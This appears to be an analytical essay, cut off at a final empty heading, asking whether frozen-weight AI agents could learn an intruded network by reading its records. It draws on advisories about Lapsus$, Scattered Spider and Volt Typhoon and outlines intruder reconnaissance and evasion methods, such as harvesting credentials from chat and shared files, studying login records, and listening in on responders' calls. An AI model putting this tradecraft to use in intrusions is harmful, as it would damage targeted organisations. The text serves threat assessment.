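# Can an AI intruder learn a target network by reading it? Reconnaissance in the context window as a substitute for learning

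## The claim and the concepts it needs

A network intrusion is an unauthorised entry into an organisation's computer systems, usually to steal data, spy or extort money. The intruder typically gains access to one machine among hundreds or thousands, and then has to find out what the others do, which accounts control them and where the valuable data is. Skilled people have done this for decades, and AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions, can now do some of it too. Security researchers disagree about how much damage these agents could do.

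The claim is that an agent can learn most of what a newcomer needs to know about a network by reading its listings, configuration files and documents. This answers the objection that people become good at a job by doing it, whereas today's language models do not change while they work, so an agent should remain a newcomer on every network it enters, however long it stays.

### What stays fixed and what changes

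A language model handles text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its behaviour comes from its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. When training ends, the developer freezes the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers release improved versions, but a given version does not learn from its users. A frozen-weight model is one whose weights stay the same however much it reads or does.

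Developers have reasons to leave it that way. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news feature from early 2026, adds that bad actors could easily corrupt a model that updated on every piece of user feedback.

The context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, does change. According to Transformer, several models had windows of one to two million tokens by early 2026, or about 750,000 to 1.5 million words. Text in the window alters what the model does next, which researchers call in-context learning. The effect disappears when the session ends and the window empties.

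An agent is a model run in a loop. It chooses an action, such as listing the contents of a folder, receives the result, and chooses again. The scaffold is an ordinary program around the model that runs the actions and manages what enters the window. When the window fills up, the scaffold can replace the older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. It can also save notes to a file and load them into the next session. Transformer compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories, so he tattoos clues on his body.

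### The objection from learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the best-known version of the objection in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce his show by tidying transcripts, picking clips and drafting passages of essays. He scored them five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they never improved. His human editors had improved over the months by noticing small things about him and the audience, and he had no way to make a model do the same.

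Patel's analogy is a child learning the saxophone by blowing, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student gets one attempt, then writes advice for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Patel thinks no instructions, however refined, would enable a student to play. He repeated the point in 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, arguing against having agents write notes for their own later sessions because at some point the experience has to go into the brain.

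The second part of the objection is that most skill is local to a particular workplace. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel answers that the training would have to cover how this particular laboratory prepares its slides, and would have to be repeated for each new small task and each new laboratory. People don't need these training runs. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he also estimated that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the difference close to a millionfold, which is the top of the range; the bottom is nearer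 fifty thousandfold. Even at the bottom of that range, a learner that needs so much data seems poorly equipped to learn a new workplace from a few days' exposure.

Patel's examples come from office work, and applying them to intrusion is an extra but natural step. A human intruder who has spent two months inside a company has presumably learned a good deal about how it runs, whereas a frozen-weight model starts its thousandth session there with nothing from the earlier ones except whatever notes it reads.

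Transformer reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him on the podcast that the gap matters. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong that collects forecasts, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in October 2025 listed the lack of continual learning among the reasons good agents would take about a decade.

### Who doubts it

Two concessions in Patel's original essay matter a great deal for intrusion. He says models become useful partway through a session, once they have seen a few of his corrections, but lose that understanding when the session ends. He also partly exempts software engineering from his doubts about written summaries, because so much of that work is text. Even there, he complains that a coding agent would undo an improvement it had worked out with him, because the compacted summary had dropped the reason for it.

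In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that users of the company's coding agent rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that code is special because the codebase is a kind of external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as agreement. If reading the codebase supplies what a new engineer would take six months to absorb, he said, then "the model just did it in the context". Both seem right about code, which leaves a narrower question about which other kinds of work already have the necessary knowledge written down.

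Patel's one piece of hard evidence was a study from the previous year, in which experienced developers working on codebases they already knew felt faster with AI help but got about 20% less done. The study is a good reason to distrust anyone's impression of how well a model has learned a codebase. It is weaker evidence about intruders, because the developers had years of familiarity with their code and used models that are now several generations old.

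Amodei argues more broadly that reading can give AI most of what it would gain from continual learning. He described in-context learning as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term", and estimated that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He also said that perhaps all of the national security effects he worries about could occur without continual learning. He sells AI, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm, but it gives him little reason to exaggerate the technology's dangers to national security.

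Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that the missing ability, as Patel describes it, does not matter for the path AI is on. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented under Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that models are worse than people at judging their own work and at learning much from each experience, but that both are differences of degree and are shrinking. The most concrete account in *Perspectives on continual learning* comes from the policy writer Dean Ball, who reported in February 2026 that a coding agent starting a new project on his machine had looked through an unrelated one from two months earlier, found a problem he had run into with a dataset, and planned around it. The agent learned of the problem by reading the old project's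 files, without any change to the model.

The same post reports a survey of about ten people, mostly AI safety researchers, whose answers varied widely. All the answers fell on one side of the midpoint for only three of the 18 numerical questions. Forecasts of when models will learn on the job differ just as much. Patel gave even odds for 2032, while Amodei told Patel there was a good chance within a year or two. If Amodei is right, the objection to AI intruders would no longer apply, but the reply to it is meant to hold even if he is wrong.

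### Where an agent can keep what it learns

Some of this disagreement is about words. For the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, continual learning means changes to the weights, and looking something up in a stored file does not count. The LessWrong sequence to which *Perspectives on continual learning* belongs uses the term more widely, for any lasting update to an agent during use, and lists five places where one can go:

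- the weights, through further training;
- the context window, if it is long enough to hold the agent's earlier attempts;
- stored notes, which the agent reads back when it needs them;
- the scaffold, whose program the agent or a person can rewrite;
- the tools, to which an agent can add by writing new ones.

The wider definition of continual learning is more useful for judging what an intruder can do. Agents with frozen weights already meet it in a modest way, since an agent that maps half a network on Monday and saves the map can continue from that map on Tuesday.

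According to the sequence, this probably won't be enough for everything. It argues that language models handle large amounts of interrelated detail in the context window badly, and predicts that some work, above all open-ended scientific research, will require changes to the weights. Its thought experiment considers a model with no modern science in its training. Training that model on modern science would be a far better way to get useful scientific ideas from it than pasting a library of modern science into a very long window. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further in *You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn*, arguing that if the right idea lies far outside anything the model can entertain, no amount of context will enable the model to reach it.

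How much of this carries over to intrusion depends on how unfamiliar a new network is to the model. Most networks are made of familiar products arranged in a new way. A model can learn about the operating systems, the directory software and the ways administrators tend to misconfigure them in training. The new information is which machine does what and who may log in to it, which is much closer to Ball's dataset than to a library of unknown science. The worry about interrelated detail still applies, since a large network contains a great deal of it. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* likewise treats today's windows as too short to support much continual learning. However, its example is a work history kept as screenshots, whereas listings and configuration files are plain text, which takes far fewer tokens for the same facts.

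### The reply in four premises

The argument depends on distinguishing three kinds of knowledge, which a hospital network can illustrate. General skill is useful on any network, and it comes from a person's training or is stored in a model's weights. It includes knowing how hospitals' directory software works and how to move from one machine to another. Target knowledge is true of one place only, such as the fact that this hospital keeps its appointments on a particular server, or that a contractor's old account still works. Local judgment is a sense of what is normal, important or risky on this one network, such as knowing that a 3 a.m. login from radiology is not unusual because the night staff share a workstation. The boundary between target knowledge and local judgment is not sharp, since somebody could write down the fact about the night staff, though usually nobody does.

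With those terms, the reply runs as follows.

1. To succeed, an intruder needs general skill and target knowledge.
2. Most target knowledge sits in records that an intruder can read.
3. A frozen-weight model can read those records and act on them.
4. An intruder can do serious harm without the rest.

If all four premises hold, frozen weights do not by themselves protect an unfamiliar network from serious harm. Agents might still be worse than veteran human intruders, fail because they lack general skill, or run into good defences. Premise 1 is only that an intruder needs both ingredients. Premise 4 adds that they are enough, and it is the only premise that covers local judgment and tacit knowledge, the kind people use without having put it into words.

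Premise 1, that intruders need knowledge of their target, is the least disputed part of the argument. It would be supported by evidence that competent human intruders spend much of their time learning about the network they have entered. If serious intrusions turned out to succeed with hardly any reconnaissance, premise 1 would be false, but this would weaken the objection more than the reply, because intruders would have so little to learn.

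After a breach, investigators often reconstruct which files the intruder opened and which listings the intruder made. They can then check whether each fact that mattered came from a record or from weeks of watching the staff. Premise 2 fails if the decisive facts keep coming from watching. These reconstructions will tend to make written sources look more important than they were, because opening a document leaves a trace in the logs, while working something out from long observation mostly does not.

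The best evidence on premise 3 is a controlled test on a network the model has never seen, ideally running the same model with and without the records. If an agent fails such a test because it does not know how to carry out an attack, it lacks general skill, and reading more about the target would not have helped. A failure counts against the premise when the agent had the decisive fact in its context window and did not use it. Real incidents involve live defenders, which tests lack, but people often steer the agents and the public accounts are incomplete, so it is harder to tell how much the model worked out for itself.

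Whether premise 4 holds depends on how much harm counts as serious. Cases where intruders did great damage after a short stay, with most of the network still unmapped, would support it. Intrusions that failed because the intruder misread what was normal on the network would count against it. So would any kind of harm that only a patient intruder familiar with the network can inflict, and years of unnoticed spying is the most obvious candidate. Reliability matters less for an intruder than for an employee. A tool that does its job half the time was no use to Patel as an editor, but an intruder who fails against half of all targets has still broken into the other half, unless the failures warn the rest in time.

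## What human intruders learn about a network and where they find it

Testing premise 2, that most knowledge about a target network sits in records an intruder can read, doesn't require an AI agent. Investigators have published detailed accounts of what some human intruders looked at, and readers can often tell from them which facts came from listings and files and which came from watching or asking people.

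### Six kinds of target knowledge

An intruder can get a fact about a network in four ways. The quickest is to query a machine for a list. Most large organisations keep their accounts in a directory, a central database that ordinary programs query all day, and an intruder with a normal employee's login can usually retrieve the names of accounts, groups and machines from it. Security researchers call this enumeration when it is done systematically. An intruder can also read something a person wrote or a program saved, such as a manual, a chat message or a record of logins. For other facts, the intruder has to watch people at work, for example by recording an employee's keystrokes or sitting in on a meeting. The last way is to ask, usually by phoning an employee under a false name.

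Premise 2 covers listing and reading. The table starts with the kinds of knowledge that are easiest to list.

| Target knowledge | How intruders usually get it | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software versions | List, machine by machine | Why an old version is still running |
| Accounts and permissions | List, from the directory | Who really uses an account, and who shares it |
| Layout: which machines exist and how they connect | List; read network diagrams | Machines that their account cannot reach |
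| Where valuable data sits | Read file shares, internal wikis and code stores; list server names | Which data matters most to the owner |
| How staff work | Read procedures, chat and login records; watch; ask | Habits and shortcuts that nobody wrote down |
| How defenders respond | List the security software; read response plans and chat; watch the response | What a particular analyst would let pass |

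Most public reports on intrusions describe these activities with the labels of ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' methods kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. Its Discovery category covers what an intruder finds out from inside, such as the accounts, groups, services and running programs on a machine. Collection covers gathering the material the intruder came for, including by searching internal document sites and mailboxes. This division makes premise 2 harder to test, because an intruder may search a document site only to learn how the company's remote login works, and that search can still fall under Collection. Phone calls to staff mostly appear in a third category, Reconnaissance, so a reader who looked only at Discovery would wrongly conclude that intruders rarely ask people for information.

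### Knowing a network better than its owners

The best-known statement about how much intruders learn comes from Rob Joyce, who in 2013 became head of Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). His public talk at the Enigma security conference, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), covered what defenders could do to make his unit's work harder. Fortune (2016) quoted him as saying that the key to the unit's success was "knowing that network better than the people who set it up". The Register (2016) reported a slightly weaker version, in which this was true in many cases.

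Joyce also rejected the popular belief that agencies like his rely mainly on zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. According to security writer Bruce Schneier's summary in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, Joyce divided an intrusion into six phases. Reconnaissance comes first, followed by breaking in, securing continued access, installing tools, moving to other machines and taking the data.

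This evidence strongly supports premise 1, that intruders need target knowledge. Whether it supports premise 2 is less clear, because an agency could come to know a network that well either by listing everything on it or by watching it for a year. The likeliest reason an outsider could know a network better than its builders is that they remember the design, while the intruder lists what is there now, including forgotten test servers and temporary accounts that nobody closed. Joyce's advice to defenders fits this explanation. eWeek reported that he told them to know the devices and security technologies inside their own networks, and an intruder can list both. But he was speaking for one of the best-resourced intelligence agencies in the world, and criminals may get by knowing far less.

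### Records that give access

Lapsus$, a loose group with eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers, attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, reviewed Lapsus$ together with several similar groups because investigators had trouble telling their attacks apart.

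Once inside, these groups used information from companies' written procedures, chat tools and help-desk tickets. The Board found that they often gained wider permissions by searching for passwords and keys that staff had left exposed. In one case, administrators' passwords were in a spreadsheet. In others, the keys to a company's cloud systems were in Slack, a workplace chat service, and a powerful account's login details were in a script on a badly secured shared drive. The intruders also found written instructions for accessing source code. Because the credentials were genuine, their use looked like normal staff activity in the logs.

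None of this took much understanding of the companies. A password in a spreadsheet works for anyone who finds it, so getting it is more like searching than learning a job. This supports the reply, since the decisive piece of target knowledge was a line of text. But the approach had limits. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, some of the attacks were "smash-and-grab", and the intruders sometimes missed more valuable data because they put speed ahead of strategy. They could get in without knowing what the victim most needed to protect. Even so, if the reports and attackers' own claims that the Board lists are right, they did a good deal of harm, including copying and then deleting 50 terabytes of data, with a COVID-19 database in it, from one government agency outside the United States.

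Scattered Spider, a criminal group that targets large companies and their help desks, searches more methodically. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint advisory last updated in July 2025, describes what members often do once they have secured access. They search the company's internal document sites, look for documents about where it stores credentials, and find instructions for logging in to the virtual private network (VPN) that staff use to connect from outside. They also list the contents of the company's directory and locate its backups. On Amazon's cloud service, they turn on Amazon's inventory tool and use it to choose which machines to move to next.

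The FBI does not give a purpose for every item, but most are easy to guess. VPN instructions let an intruder log in as an employee would. Ransomware gangs, who encrypt a victim's files and charge for the key, look for backups because a victim with good backups doesn't need to pay. The inventory tool illustrates Joyce's point, since an intruder can use it to get an up-to-date list of machines, which the company itself may never have done.

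### Records that show what to attack

An intruder in a water company's office network is still far from being able to interfere with the pumps. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, appears to have been preparing for that kind of interference. The main source is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the NSA, the FBI and other agencies in February 2024. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war. It had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

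In one case the group took diagrams and documents about industrial equipment from a file server. The files covered the control systems that supervise a plant remotely, and relays and switchgear, which protect and switch electrical circuits. CISA calls such material crucial for understanding these systems and potentially affecting them. In another compromise the intruders looked through folders of facilities data that included construction drawings.

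An intrusion at a water utility is the clearest example of a listing substituting for local experience. Over nine months the intruders moved from machine to machine until they reached a server next to the industrial equipment. There they listed the connections saved in an administrator's remote-login program. The entries potentially gave them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. An employee might take months to learn which systems an administrator connects to and where they are, but the program had saved all of this in one place.

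The intruders did not sabotage the utility, so we don't know whether diagrams and a list of connections would have been enough to do so. They might have opened the wrong valve, or one that an operator would have closed again by hand. Premise 2 is harder to defend in cases where intruders had to understand how a bank or an industrial plant operated before they could achieve their goal. These include the Carbanak and Bangladesh Bank thefts, the attacks on the Ukrainian grid, and Stuxnet.

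### How staff work and how defenders respond

Premise 2 is harder to defend for the last two rows of the table, because people's habits are likely to include things nobody wrote down. Even so, Volt Typhoon learned a surprising amount from records. Before breaking in, its members studied the target's layout, its security measures, the typical behaviour of its users and the identities of key technical staff, partly through web searches and the target's own website. Once inside, they extracted records of successful logins, which CISA takes as a sign that they wanted to study who logs in and when. In some intrusions they may have used stolen credentials only during working hours, so as not to set off alerts about unusual activity.

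Login records let an intruder learn a network's routines by reading instead of watching. Watching for when a hospital's night staff log in would take weeks. But the hospital's computers already record logins, and an intruder who copies the log on the first day gets the past weeks at once. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a post by the head of the consulting arm of the security company Mandiant, describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs, so on many networks a newcomer can read about three months of history. The log does not contain the reason for a pattern, though. It would show the 3 a.m. logins from radiology but not that the night staff share a workstation, and an intruder who guessed wrong about the reason might also guess wrong about which other logins would pass unnoticed.

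Volt Typhoon also watched users. CISA describes a file on one victim's server that recorded a user's keystrokes, the windows the user moved between, and the times. In another case the intruders targeted an administrator's browsing history, then about four months later the same person's saved passwords. The agencies think the group uses such data partly to find administrators' personal email addresses, and through them to learn of network changes that might affect its access. Some of its commands also looked experimental, since the operators adjusted and repeated them. This kind of learning by trial and error can fit into a single session.

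Asking people is the clearest exception to premise 2. Scattered Spider members first phone a company's help desk to find out how it resets passwords. They then make more calls to collect the personal details the help desk will ask for, and finally call posing as an employee to request a reset. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Lapsus$-type groups used similar tricks to learn about a target's personnel, structure and crisis procedures. Some also paid insiders. Lapsus$ advertised up to $20,000 a week for access at telecommunications companies so it could take over customers' phone numbers.

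A company may well have written down its reset procedure, but an intruder who is still outside the network cannot open the document. These calls therefore show that some decisive knowledge comes from people. However, they give little support to the objection from learning on the job, because the caller learns the procedure in a few conversations and can put it in a note. The objection needs facts that an intruder could learn only through long exposure.

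Intruders can learn how the defenders are reacting in the same way. Scattered Spider's members often search a victim's chat and email for mentions of their own intrusion. They also frequently join the conference calls where the security team discusses how to remove them. The FBI thinks they do this to find out how the team is hunting them and to prepare new ways in. Although a call is live rather than a written record, an intruder who listens for an hour or so learns the defenders' plan as they make it. Defenders can cut off this source more easily than most. The Board noted that highly effective organisations had separate communication channels, so that responders could coordinate without the intruders listening.

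### How long intruders stay

How long intruders stay on a network roughly limits how much they can learn by being there. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the intrusions that Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, the number of days from break-in to detection, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Dwell time was a week or less in 41.5% of cases and more than six months in nearly 12%.

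Criminals often move from the first machine to a second within an hour. CrowdStrike, another security company, calls the time between the break-in and this move "breakout time". In its 2026 Global Threat Report, CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. Salivio (2026) reported in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* that one intruder began copying data out within four minutes of entry. Both firms' figures come from their own customers and monitoring, and both firms sell protection against the threat they are measuring.

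An intruder who reaches a second machine in 29 minutes has no time to learn the habits of an office, and is relying on general skill and whatever a few listings return. A move made in 27 seconds is probably automated. But breakout time covers only this first step, which takes one working credential and one machine that accepts it. The intruder may need far more knowledge of the target later on.

Dwell time has a different weakness. It ends when someone detects the intruder, so an intruder who meant to stay for a year but was caught on the fifth day counts as a short stay. Mandiant's most useful figure is therefore the median for cases in which the intruders revealed themselves, usually through a ransom note, because they chose when to do so. That median was seven days. The intruders may have spent some of that time waiting, so a typical extortionist probably needs less than a week of work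 to learn enough about the network.

How much an intruder needs to know depends on the goal. Extortion often requires knowing less about each victim because it is opportunistic. A gang with many possible victims can drop the difficult ones, and it tends to target things that nearly every company has, such as a directory and backups. Many gangs also divide the work. Kutscher reports that where one group broke in and passed the access to another, the median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) describes a case in which the second group was working by hand about 70 minutes after the infection and went on to destroy the backups and deploy ransomware.

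So the short stays are better evidence for premise 4, that an intruder can do serious harm without long familiarity, than for premise 2. They also aren't typical of espionage, where Mandiant's median was 122 days. Intrusions with one particular stealthy backdoor, a hidden program that keeps a way in open, lasted nearly 400 days on average. The overall median of 14 days can't simply be attributed to crime, because Mandiant saw attempts to make money in only 30% of its cases, although the other 70% presumably include some criminals whom defenders stopped early.

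Intruders can stay in a network for a long time without learning much about it. Once Volt Typhoon had working accounts, its members did little on the network apart from looking around and returning to steal fresh copies of the password database. At one victim, they probably stole copies from three servers in four years. This looks more like maintaining access than learning about the network. Kutscher describes other groups that stay to collect information, copying the traffic that passes through network devices without ever moving deeper. Still, CISA says that Volt Typhoon commits resources to understanding its targets over time. Four months of quiet access leave plenty of time for observation that investigators would struggle to detect afterwards.

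### How much is "most"

The advisories and the Board's review describe what intruders read, but do not say what share of their knowledge of the target came from records. The word "most" in premise 2 is therefore a judgment from cases, and it depends on whether one counts facts or weighs their importance. Listing yields by far the most facts, because one query to a directory can return thousands of accounts. But a single call to a help desk can be more important than all of them, since the intrusion might not have happened without it.

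The cases are a skewed sample. Government agencies write advisories to help defenders, so they focus on what defenders can fix or look for, such as passwords in shared files. Some of the organisations that Lapsus$ attacked declined to take part in the Board's review, and the Board filled gaps with press reports. The sources also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. Joyce was a member of the Board, as he recalls in *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (2023), and his former agency co-wrote the Volt Typhoon advisory.

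With those reservations, premise 2 seems well supported for layout, accounts and software, which intruders can query directly, often getting more current information than the owner has. It holds fairly well for the location of valuable data, although the smash-and-grab attacks show that intruders can read a lot and still misjudge what is worth taking. "Most" is harder to defend for the habits of staff and defenders. Login records and chat contain a good part of that information, and intruders got much of the rest within hours by asking or listening in. No published account measures the remainder, which is whatever Volt Typhoon learned by watching over the years.

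## How a model with fixed weights learns a network by reading and testing

Records only help an intruder who can use them. Premise 3 is that a model can read a network's records and act on them, even though its weights stay fixed while it reads.

### From one action to the next

In most language-model agents, memory during a session is simply text. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, call this text a scratchpad. The scaffold adds each action and its result to it, and the model reads the whole scratchpad before it chooses again. The chance that it chooses a particular action can be written as

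p(action | history; weights)

where the bar means "given". The weights are identical at every step, while the history grows:

new history = old history + action + result

Suppose the agent lists the machines on a network and one of them is called backup-2. Before the listing, the agent was very unlikely to look at backup-2, because the name appeared nowhere in its history. Afterwards, looking at backup-2 may be one of its more likely choices. After a few hundred such steps, the history describes the network in fair detail.

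Fixed weights can handle a name they have never met because of attention, the operation by which a language model draws on earlier text. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what information would be useful at this point, the key represents what kind of information a token offers, and the value is the information itself. The model compares the current query with the keys of earlier tokens, then averages their values, giving more weight to the closer matches. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) gives the formula:

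Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into shares that add up to one. Training fixes the rule for computing queries, keys and values, but their content comes from the text in the window. The model repeats the operation in many layers, so it can combine facts from different parts of that text. If one file gives a server's address and another gives the account that manages that address, the model can connect the server to the account.

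### Eight servers and three bits

A harmless, fictional example shows how much an agent can learn from a few documents. A company asks an agent to find its personnel records before an office move. The records are on one of eight servers, each equally likely as far as the agent knows. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The agent starts with log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty, because three yes-or-no questions that each halve the list would identify the server.

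The agent first reads an inventory. Only two of the eight servers run the database software that the records need, which rules out six and leaves one bit of uncertainty. The agent then opens the payroll program's configuration file, which lists one of those two, server A, as the location of the records. Files like this are right nine times in ten. By Bayes' rule, the agent should multiply the odds on server A by how many times more likely the evidence is if A is the right server than if it is not. The odds were 1 to 1 and the evidence is nine times more likely (0.9 against 0.1), so the odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. A second source, equally reliable and independent of the first, also points to A, which raises the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.988.

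| What the agent has read | Probability of server A | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.125 | 3 bits |
| The inventory | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| The inventory and the configuration file | 0.9 | 0.47 bits |
| The same, plus a copy of the configuration file | 0.9 | 0.47 bits |
| The same, plus an independent second source | 0.988 | 0.10 bits |

The copy adds no evidence because it would list server A whether or not A was right. An agent that mistook the copy for an independent source would expect to be wrong one time in 82, but would be wrong one time in ten. This mistake is easy to make on a company network, where people often paste old settings into new files.

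The agent can use the same arithmetic to rank what to look at next. For each possible question, it works out how much uncertainty each answer would leave, averages these amounts weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the average from its current uncertainty. The result is the question's expected information gain.

At the start, opening one of the eight servers at random has an expected gain of only 0.54 bits, because seven times in eight it would leave seven candidates. If the agent can count on the inventory to leave two candidates, reading it gains 2 bits, so the agent should read it first. With two servers left, the configuration file has an expected gain of 0.53 bits, compared with 0.12 for a guess from an employee who is right seven times in ten. After the agent reads the file, the independent second source has an expected gain of 0.21 bits. This is less than the fall in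 the table because there is an 18% chance that the second source will contradict the first and return the agent to even odds.

Opening one of the last two servers would settle the question, so a test is better than any amount of further reading if only information matters. But a test may require a permission the agent lacks or, for an intruder, attract attention. The best next step therefore depends on these drawbacks as well as on how much the agent would learn.

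Real agents do not calculate any of this explicitly, and they often choose their questions badly. Bouchari and colleagues gave several agents 30 hacking puzzles on deliberately vulnerable websites. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 19 of them with or without a separate planning stage, but they averaged about 32 steps per puzzle without planning or checking and 24 with both. Successful runs took about 11 steps whatever the design. The extra steps came from failed runs, in which the simplest agent tended to lose focus and pursue plausible but irrelevant ideas.

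### Whether models really update this way

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed that a model does something like the calculation above without being programmed to. In their account, the model learns during training to infer what sort of document it is reading, because documents are coherent over long stretches and the inference helps it predict the next word. When a user later supplies several examples of a task, the model uses the same ability to infer what the examples have in common. They trained small models on artificial text with this long-range coherence, and in-context learning appeared.

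*The Bayesian Reflex* gives the corresponding formula:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here D is the material in the context window, x is the question, y is a possible answer, and θ is one way the world might be, such as the records being on server A. The prediction is an average over all the possibilities, weighted by how probable the material makes each one. With eight servers, the integral is a sum of eight terms. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of such theories, reports a related result for one class of models, whose error is at most log(N)/τ, where N is the number of component models in the mixture and τ is the length of the context. Like the three bits in the example, log(N) is the information needed to find out which of N possibilities is true. Dividing it by τ means that the bound shrinks as the context gets longer.

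Researchers disagree about how literally to take the Bayesian account. An exact Bayesian reader would reach the same forecast whatever order independent examples arrived in, but Xie and colleagues found that order affected their models, and that the models sometimes did better with no examples at all. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) used a stricter test, the martingale property, which requires the expected value of the next forecast to equal the current one. In the eight-server example, an agent at 0.9 that is about to read the second source has an 82% chance of moving to 0.988 and an 18% chance of moving to 0.5, which averages to 0.9. The language models in that study violated this property, and the paper rejected the claim that in-context learning is literally Bayesian. Other theorists have shown that a suitably built transformer, the standard design for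 language models, can run an ordinary learning algorithm on the text in its window. Such an algorithm could approximate Bayes' rule, so this result need not conflict with the Bayesian account.

Premise 3 requires only that the model usually comes to favour the right server as evidence for it accumulates, even if the model does not follow Bayes' rule exactly. Departures from the rule matter more for confidence, because an agent that is swayed by the order in which it reads things, or that counts copies of the same evidence twice, may act on a guess as if it were a fact.

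### Tests where the answer is only in the text

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use knowledge available to them only in the prompt. Experts wrote 500 texts of invented, altered or very obscure material, such as the legal system of a fictional country. The texts averaged about 10,000 tokens and came with 1,899 tasks. Without the texts, the one model tested this way solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so it could not rely on its training. With the texts, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%.

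Newer models have done only slightly better. In September, the AllSpark Team's *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reported scores of 27.6% for Hy4-preview and 27.0% for Kimi K3, two Chinese models. Its comparison did not include the newest models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

These scores are less damaging to premise 3 than they look, because a task has nearly 17 requirements on average and missing one fails the whole task. *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four recent models on CL-bench Life, a companion test built from material such as group chats, activity logs and personal records. The models solved only 14.6% of the tasks but met about 70% of the individual requirements. The second figure is probably more relevant to an intruder, since one correct fact can be enough to get in. It is still low for a plan with several stages. If a plan depends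 on five facts and the agent gets each one right 70% of the time, all five will be right only about 17% of the time, unless the agent can check each fact before going on.

The models nearly always had the information they needed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the CL-bench requirements it examined to something in the task or the text. Dou and colleagues report that models ignored part of the text in more than half of the failures and misapplied it in around two thirds, with many failures involving both. In one task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had to plan an urgent drone delivery from an invented manual. It correctly refused to use a command that was not in the manual, but it left out the airspace clearance request the manual described and did not specify which drone was flying or where.

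Models are more likely to miss requirements that the user has not just repeated. Qi and colleagues found that models met 81% of requirements whose wording was largely in the final request, but only 67% of the others. One user pasted 50 chess games and mentioned being uncomfortable with chess notation. When the user asked two turns later which moves would have been better, all four models answered in chess notation.

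Making the model list what it had to find before it answered, and check its answer afterwards, raised the average share of tasks solved from 14.6% to 21.0% without changing the weights. When Qi and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on one model, they found that most of the gain came from fixed instructions, such as to read everything relevant and include every item that qualifies, and that task-specific questions added less. A scaffold builder can add both the instructions and the questions.

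How well a model does also depends on the kind of knowledge the task requires. Every model in CL-bench solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying written laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. The models did worse at giving legal advice, which requires weighing evidence and deciding which principles matter. They did worst at working out rules from raw data or simulated environments, where they solved 11.8% of tasks on average. On a network, finding out which account manages a server is like applying a written rule, while inferring what counts as normal from months of login records is like working out a rule from raw data. CL-bench therefore supports premise 3 better for target knowledge than for local judgment.

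### Reading compared with training

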